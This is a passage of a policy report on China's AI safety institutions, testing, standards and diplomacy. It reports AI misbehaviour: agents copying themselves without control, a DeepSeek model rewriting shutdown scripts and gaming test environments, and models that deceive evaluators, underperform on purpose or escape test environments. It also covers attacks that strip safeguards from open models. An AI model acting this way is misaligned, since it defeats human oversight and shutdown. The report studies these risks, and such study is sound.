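The most important difference is in testing. In April 2026 the British institute examined Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The following month the institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart, as the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* records. CnAISDA has no test results of its own to offer foreign institutes. An institute that wanted to compare results would have to deal directly with CAICT or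 the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In his part of the collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo argues that China is governing AI safety through overlapping institutions, as it does other strategic technologies such as semiconductors. He therefore thinks it was a mistake to look for a single Chinese institute. He says Shanghai is building the technical means to test models, while institutions in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

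One weakness of the arrangement, which Triolo himself points out, is that the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be judging competitors, because it develops its own models. He also found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The British institute also started without that power and relied on companies' cooperation, but it did not sell or release rival models.

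CnAISDA looks less unusual beside the networks in Canada, France and India, but its subject differs from that of the French and Indian ones. The CnAISDA initiative refers to existential risk, while neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when announcing its network. China therefore took up the original concern of the British and American institutes when newer institutes were giving it less attention.

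### The Beijing institute

Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a separate organisation. It works like a safety institute for the city, which has the same rank as a province. Neither it nor the similar body in Shanghai is a founding member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of the experts listed on CnAISDA's website.

The city's institute appears to test Chinese models itself, and in that respect it is closer to the British institute than the national network is. Its researchers also work on ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that, according to Triolo, covers AI agents that act with little supervision, AI in scientific research, robots, and catastrophic and even existential risks. But a local institute cannot represent China abroad, and there is no public sign that its findings can stop a company from releasing a model.

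Zeng has a role in both organisations, and he announced his own safety network in June 2024. It is not clear whether he wanted the Beijing institute to become the national one. If he did, the outcome was a compromise in which he lost little.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

Two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official report warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, and that regulation could follow.

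The session is good evidence of official interest, but that interest had other sources. On 21 January, three weeks before the launch, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. On 25 February the government added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial disturbances. Three days later the Politburo held another study session, on public safety, and Xi Jinping treated AI as part of national security. Concordia AI links both February events to the Third Plenum decision. By April, officials responsible for disasters and security were already treating AI in much the same way, and they had probably prepared the emergency plan long before the speeches in Paris.

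Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo that April, does not work at a member institution of CnAISDA. In July he warned a conference in Shanghai that AI that directs its own training could exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. Concordia AI was not aware of any earlier public remarks by him on frontier AI safety. The speech suggests that concern about loss of control had reached advisers outside the Tsinghua group, though it is only indirect evidence of what he told the Politburo in April.

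### Activities since mid-2025

CnAISDA held its first large event after Paris in July 2025, a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo made his statement there. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT helps to set Chinese standards, so his view matters more in practice than most professors' views. CAICT's revised company commitments came out at the same session.

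In March 2026 experts from CnAISDA met the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, at Tsinghua. The Forum presented research on how to design international agreements about extreme AI risks and how to check that countries comply, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). The meeting was useful contact with foreign researchers, but the Safe AI Forum is a private organisation, not a government institute.

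The next large meeting took place behind closed doors in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, with more than 70 participants. They included members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's ability to think. He also described his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a set of safety tests and a scale for grading how developed an organisation's safety practices are.

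Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role institutes like theirs should play. In their account, the organisers reported no joint tests or formal agreements with foreign institutes. They promised more work on testing and standards, but described CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue and did not mention staff or a budget.

Members still test models under their own names. For example, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes.

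Foreign governments also have other ways to reach China. Officials from the British and Chinese foreign ministries chaired a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2026, and officials from China's planning commission took part, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). CnAISDA is therefore not Britain's main route to the people who decide Chinese policy. The founding director of the US institute, CnAISDA's natural American partner, resigned soon after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

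### Representative office or lasting influence?

In AI Frontiers, Singer and his coauthors call CnAISDA more of an "engagement platform" than a supervision system. They think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. What is known about its resources and activities supports this. Testing models would require engineers, computing power and access to the models, and there is no sign that Beijing gave CnAISDA any of these.

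Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter more for the standing it gave its members and experts than for its own work. That effect is hard to measure because Yao, Xue and Fu all had strong government connections before CnAISDA existed.

Official documents have paid more attention to catastrophic risk since CnAISDA's launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses it in more depth. That version warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it also covers loss of control. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a third version followed in September 2026, and China's AI regulator raised loss of control and AI-aided biological threats the same month. CnAISDA's founders wanted these changes, but the first version of the framework had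 already mentioned biological and chemical weapons and loss of control in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA existed.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the July conference in Shanghai would give an early indication of CnAISDA's influence, depending on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. By that standard, its early influence was small. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. The revised company commitments added the prevention of frontier risks but did not define those risks.

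Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, returned from Shanghai in July 2026 with the impression that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about controlling information and that companies treated safety as compliance. He found more interest in loss of control over AI at some of the safety institutions, but very little at the companies building the models. He therefore expected it to be easier to arrange cooperation against criminals and terrorists than on loss of control.

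Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a long report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was probably CAICT, which published a report on AI safety in November 2025. If so, one of CnAISDA's founding members gives loss of control a lower priority than Yao and Zeng do.

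## Safety research, model testing and company commitments

CnAISDA runs no tests and has no research programme of its own, so China's technical engagement depends on universities, a few laboratories and the companies that build the models. Foreign scientists can check this work more easily than a speech or a joint statement, because they can repeat a published test.

### Counting the papers

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that Brian Tse founded, publishes the usually cited count of Chinese AI safety papers. In the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it counted an average of nearly 15 frontier AI safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that.

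Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only those about large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research, which excluded many safety papers on smaller systems. Alignment was the most common subject. Few papers were about the interpretability of frontier models, which means explaining what happens inside them.

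It also identified the groups behind the papers. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually supervise the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, though some were only loosely Chinese. One of them, Microsoft Research Asia, belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's safety papers came from researchers based in the United States.

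Output has since grown roughly fourfold. Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The comparison is inexact because these figures are for single months, while the 2024 figure is a six-month average. The 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Research on large models also grew quickly worldwide in these years, and the count does not show whether safety's share of that research rose in China.

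### What the researchers studied

By early 2024 some Chinese groups were already testing for the dangers that worried their foreign colleagues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had written more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University had tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Another set of tests from Shanghai checked models for Chinese values such as harmony and for the usual standards of harmlessness.

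A 2025 study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, concerns the first Beijing red line, on copying. The researchers confronted AI agents with either a sudden rise in demand on the system they managed or a cut in the resources they ran on. They watched whether each agent recognised the problem, decided to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the 21 models tended towards uncontrolled copying. Both scenarios gave the model a practical reason to copy itself, so the result is better evidence of what models may do under pressure than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

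Other groups worked on open-weight models, which Chinese developers release in large numbers. Researchers at South China University of Technology tried to stop users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. They taught the model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when the user asks how to make a bomb. If an attacker tries to train the harmful answers back in, the model loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes much less useful.

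Nick Corvino, in a ChinaTalk essay quoted by EconoTimes, described independent safety researchers, who work outside the established institutions, as having "basically no money". This is an informed observer's impression, as nobody has published figures for how much independent groups receive. Foreign donors cannot easily fund these researchers, because China's law on overseas nonprofits requires a foreign organisation to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

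### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Two organisations do much of the testing that foreigners cite. The Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one in ten of the papers that Concordia AI counts. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. Safety was not its stated focus in 2024.

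Concordia AI is much smaller and has no official status. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, calls it a social enterprise (*AI Policy in China*). It began mainly by bringing people together and providing information to foreigners, and has since moved into testing. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia staff briefed OpenAI employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. At the time, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models.

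Concordia AI now counts China's AI safety papers, tests Chinese models, advises Chinese companies for a fee and explains all of this to readers abroad. Few other organisations could do this work, but foreign readers rely heavily on one source.

### The risk framework of July 2025

In July 2025 the two organisations published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

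The framework has two kinds of threshold, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. The developer of a model below the yellow line can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Above the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. The IDAIS scientists had asked for early-warning thresholds of this kind in Venice ten months earlier.

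| Risk area | Results in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; strategic deception | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

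No model crossed a red line in any area. This is reassuring only to the extent that the lines were well chosen. The testers chose them, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models. The self-replication result also looks milder than the finding in the laboratory's study of 21 models. Different tests can easily give different results, so it makes sense to be cautious about any single one.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, saw the tests as a sign that Chinese researchers were studying the same risks as their British and American counterparts, with similar methods. AI Frontiers reported that the Shanghai team used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. But Singer and his coauthors judged that Chinese work on testing remained far less developed than American and British work.

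### Tracking the risk

Concordia AI set up a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform because one-off tests do not show whether models are becoming more dangerous. The platform repeatedly tests leading models with standard questions and deliberate attacks, and gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results. Over a year, the highest risk index for any model rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track a running maximum, which can never fall, so they describe the riskiest models rather than the typical one. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. In cyberattacks, it rose early and then fell for models from DeepSeek,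 Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models available, so the index evidently reflects good safeguards as well as dangerous ability.

A Chinese organisation was thus publishing results in which American models looked safer than Chinese ones, which is fairly good evidence that it was not adjusting its findings to suit Chinese companies.

For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests between versions could explain part of the increase, but its direction matches the forecast about cyberattacks that the IDAIS scientists had made in London that April.

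### One promise in three versions

Companies can do more about these risks than outside testers can, because they decide when to release a model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, that defined the level of severe risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

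Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In October 2025, eight months after the Paris summit, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance among signatories from other countries was also uneven.

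The second version, a Chinese one, came in December 2024, when an industry alliance under CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models could and could not do, and set up the internal structures this required. The text closely resembles the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had not signed. For a Chinese company, a pledge to a domestic alliance is politically easier than one to the British and South Korean governments.

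When CAICT issued the revised commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, DeepSeek, then the Chinese developer best known abroad, was not among the signatories. Nobody has publicly explained why. DeepSeek may have objected to something in the text or simply not attended.

According to Lee, DeepSeek tested its models for frontier risks at the time but kept the results private. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. By then, Zhipu was nine months past the Seoul deadline for publishing one.

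In September 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the safety disclosures of nine leading Chinese developers. They had released 857 models since 2021, and 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety test result that a reader could match to the model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only nine models had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

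The count of 857 releases from nine companies must give minor versions the same weight as flagship models, so the percentage probably exaggerates the problem. The figure for results published at launch is more damaging, because a test published months after an open-weight release comes too late to affect the decision to release the model. The companies may have run tests in private, but they had promised openness as well as testing.

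Lee attributes the poor record to Chinese developers worrying more about breaking existing rules, especially on politically sensitive content, than about future dangers. A company can lose its business within the year if its model produces unacceptable content about the Communist Party. No regulator is known to have punished a Chinese company for failing to test whether its model resists being switched off.

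In August 2026, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) credited Zhipu with two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer: a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model and a billion-dollar investment in interpretability. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents.

### Outside testers examine DeepSeek

DeepSeek had dropped off the list in 2025, but a year later it went further than the pledge required by commissioning an outside test of its V4 Pro model and letting the testers publish the results. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the testers agreed their fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. It compares the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

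| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a whole attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to catch than its predecessor; avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but less often than the other models |
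| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them |

DeepSeek can add guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, when people use V4 Pro through the company's own service, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Attackers who adapted their methods to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. V4 Pro was less capable of harm than the leading models in all five areas, but Concordia AI warned that a weaker model with poor protection can still be riskier to release.

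The model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and the testers asked readers to treat those results cautiously. It also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task. The IDAIS scientists had raised the same problem in Shanghai in 2025.

The testers used the model only through its online interface and did not examine its inner workings. They published on 26 November 2026. If the "0813" in the model's name is a release date, people had already been using it for more than three months.

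### How TC260 took up frontier risks

Safety tests that are now voluntary would matter more if Chinese standards required them. Such standards would come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but TC260 uses it to plan its technical standards.

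TC260 released version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It drafted the document with two research bodies close to the regulator, other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could exceed what people can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. It also calls for China to study common norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

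TC260 warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. The science ministry's 2021 norms had described none of these dangers. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately did worse on tests. It also mentions a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real outside systems, presumably the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face that summer.

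TC260 also points out that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to inspect rules that one company designs alone.

Other parts of the framework reflect Beijing's older priorities. Promoting AI innovation is still the "first priority" (第一要务), and illegal content remains among the risks. The framework also lists foreign export controls, a US policy, as a threat to the supply of chips and software. An American negotiator could agree with nearly everything in the box on deceptive models, which comes a few pages before the entry on export controls.

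TC260's practical guidance has developed more slowly than its framework. In September 2025 the committee issued guidelines for AI emergencies, with four levels of severity. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines cover illegal content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems but, as Concordia AI pointed out, not loss of control. The committee's 2026 priorities for standards include agents and guardrails, which bear on frontier risks, as well as personal data and chatbots that imitate people.

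In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers cannot tell from them which company's model failed.

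### Accepting each other's tests

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Under mutual recognition, a regulator abroad could accept a test done in Shanghai without repeating it. This would save companies time, and governments could compare models without exchanging them.

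The chair suggested this without giving a detailed plan, and it would be hard to carry out because each country would have to trust the other's testers. The working group's vice-chairs include officials from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. An American agency would be reluctant to send them details of how a model finds flaws in software.

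Some scientists have worked together without such an agreement. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested AI models that design proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Their attacks got past the safety filters up to 70 percent of the time. In April 2024, Chinese and Western companies helped write or review two standards for testing the security of AI systems. Employees of Ant Group wrote most of one, and contributors to the two included people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

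Governments have done much less together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes runs its joint tests without China. In 2025 the American institute tested DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's help, which was possible because their weights are open. It reported that the models were much easier to hijack than American ones. The institute was assessing a rival's models, and Chinese testers had no part in choosing the methods.

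Singapore is in a better position to work with Chinese laboratories. Its regulators already bring Chinese and American researchers together for the Singapore Consensus, in which Casper and Mindermann devote a section to secure infrastructure for testing. An institute in Singapore can also exchange methods and results with BAAI more easily than an American one, because the Entity List restricts American technology but not Singaporean findings. A test run by both Singapore and a Chinese laboratory would be a modest trial of Zhou's proposal, and would put far fewer secrets at risk than one between Beijing and Washington.

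## Conferences and organisations run from China

China can hold a conference without the foreign consent it needs for joint tests. The World AI Conference (WAIC) has met in Shanghai every year since 2018, and its Chinese hosts choose the subjects and main speakers. On 16 July 2026, the day before the ninth conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

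### From industry fair to diplomatic meeting

WAIC grew out of the 2017 national plan. Shanghai's leaders wanted to attract companies and researchers, and their action plan for 2019 to 2021 made the conference one of the city's platforms for gathering innovation resources from around the world, according to Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. WAIC is still Shanghai's project. By contrast, the Cyberspace Administration runs the comparable World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026*.

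Governance was a topic from the beginning, though only in general terms. In a letter to the 2018 conference, Xi Jinping wrote that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries should explore them together. The best-known early session was a 2019 debate between Elon Musk, who thought people underestimated AI, and Alibaba founder Jack Ma, who was not worried.

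The conference began to cover frontier safety and attract senior politicians in 2024. Premier Li Qiang opened it that July and was the highest-ranking official to have attended by then, according to Concordia AI. The organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the conference's name and issued a Shanghai Declaration that supported both AI development and AI safety. Andrew Yao warned of risks to computer networks, society and human survival, and wanted norms for the largest models soon.

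On 5 July 2024 Concordia AI held a forum on frontier safety at the conference. According to Concordia AI, the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Gao Wen, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, and one subject was the limits of existing safety methods. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented his "45-degree law" at the same conference. This is the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of one against the other.

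In 2025 the conference held its first plenary session on safety, which CnAISDA ran. But Concordia AI counted only one more forum on AI safety and governance than the year before, 16 out of more than 100, compared with 15 in 2024.

Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo in April, spoke in the main forum about AI that improves itself. He warned that people could lose control of it, and that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. He made this argument against racing at an event where Chinese companies were showing their latest products.

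Geoffrey Hinton came to the conference from the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, on what was apparently his first visit to China. He compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub, which is safe only if its owner can be sure it will not want to kill anyone when it grows up. Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. At a separate meeting, Hinton told Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks he probably discussed loss of control in detail with the officials, as he had in his public speeches, but the official accounts do not include which risks they discussed.

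### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended for the first time in 2026. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he makes four main points, in this order: openness and the encouragement of open-source AI, safety, respect for different cultures, and reform of global governance.

On safety, Xi called for much the same measures as the Politburo had in April 2025. Near the end, he spoke of forestalling loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised loss of control at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

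Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thinks the first term could refer to flaws in the design of models, but she also cites an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, which treats human control more broadly as the preservation of human judgement and power. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, finds that Xi's categories overlap with Western concerns about misaligned systems and misuse. His words fit both interpretations and are too brief to establish whether he fears a model that deceives its makers, but officials who already worry about that can now quote him.

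Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing in DigiChina, gives more weight to the passage's position in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in a list. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models, which made the risks less distant and gave Beijing a reason to show foreign customers that it shared their concerns.

The word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is ambiguous in this speech too. Early on, Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version translates the word as "security", while the bilingual version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety". "Safety" fits better here, because the question is about how algorithms behave. A few paragraphs later, Xi plainly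 means national security when he objects to countries "overstretching" that concept in AI. He does not name the United States, but its export controls are the obvious target.

### What scientists do that officials do not

Xi encouraged open source without mentioning its dangers. Long and Wang (2026) report in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that researchers at a science forum in Shanghai the same day argued about how far openness should go. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, said he strongly favoured open source but accepted that some knowledge is dangerous once it spreads. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, wanted developers to remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data, as the IDAIS scientists had proposed in London. He also wanted cloud companies to check who was using high-risk capabilities, though these checks would not cover people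 who run a model on their own computers.

Chinese speakers were just as blunt about current safety methods. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said that developers could no longer make a model safe by adding patches and guardrails from outside, because a model that can reason and plan can find the gaps and strategically deceive people. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) distinguished between systems that dare not do harm, cannot do harm and do not want to. He thought most current work aimed at the first, through laws and punishments, and was far from achieving the other two. The science ministry was the forum's official adviser, but this evidently did not stop speakers from making such criticisms.

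Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory organised the forum, was more worried about what AI could not yet do. He said its success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 percent over the past year, but the best large model still completed only 3 percent of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish. He said this was because a computer can check a program in seconds, while an experiment may take months.

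Two days later Concordia AI held another safety forum. The main speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open-weight models, global governance and AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI. Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) reports that Bengio warned that safeguards might not keep up with AI's growing abilities. The second version of Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, came out at the forum, along with a draft report on responding to emergencies caused by frontier AI.

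State television covered the event the same morning. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (Wang and Gao, 2026) lists loss of control over AI agents among the event's three themes. In 2024 specialists had discussed this subject at one of many side events, and by 2026 state media treated it as ordinary conference news.

Officials speak differently from scientists. Samm Sacks of New America, writing in DigiChina, describes careful language on the main stage and more searching discussion in the smaller sessions, where speakers asked whether AI agents should have legal status and liability, and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number for life. At the 2025 ministers' meeting, which included more than 30 countries and international organisations, Hinton and Zheng had spoken about loss of control, while the science minister, Yin Hejun, had named technological monopolies and unequal access as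 major challenges.

Scientists and policy scholars also use the conference week to meet in private. In 2025 Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

### Tsinghua's forums

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) holds a separate yearly event, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The institute's *Outcome Report* lists outcome reports for every year from 2021 to 2025. The University of Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology co-hosted the 2025 forum in Melbourne in late November (I-AIIG, *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025*, 2025).

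The forum's theme was "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?", so its main concern was access rather than catastrophic risk. Tsinghua shares the forum with foreign universities and is willing to hold it abroad, which makes it less of a Chinese platform than WAIC.

The institute has also run a forum at WAIC every year since 2023. At the 2026 session, on 18 July, Xue argued that the question was now how to govern AI in practice, rather than whether to govern it (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action*, 2026). He presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, which showed that in many of them AI was developing faster than the institutions to govern it. A Tsinghua colleague released a framework for assessing the risks of AI agents. UN agencies supported the forum, and the speakers included Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation.

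### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a summit in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before. The initiative is a non-binding statement of China's position. It supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI, and calls for developing countries to have more say.

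The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC on 26 July 2025, makes 13 proposals. They include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global system for exchanging information about threats, more spending on research into how models work, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan also calls for clean power, data centres and common standards for computing power, so that poorer countries can build AI services suited to their own conditions (English text in Digital Watch, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

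The foreign ministry published the plan on its own website, so it was clearly official policy. But Concordia AI doubted that it would have much practical effect, because it came out under the conference's name and did not assign the work to any ministry.

Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, the founding agreement made WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises WAICO's aim as AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and does not mention inspections,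 safety tests or voting rules.

| | Legal status | Safety | Development and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | Statement of China's position | Testing by level of risk; human control | Opposition to blocs and monopolies; more say for developing countries |
| Action Plan, 2025 | 13 non-binding proposals | Mutually recognised tests; threat information; emergency response; open-source guidelines | Power, data centres and computing standards; help for poorer countries |
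| WAICO, 2026 | Independent intergovernmental organisation | "Safe" development as a general aim | International cooperation; benefits for all humanity |

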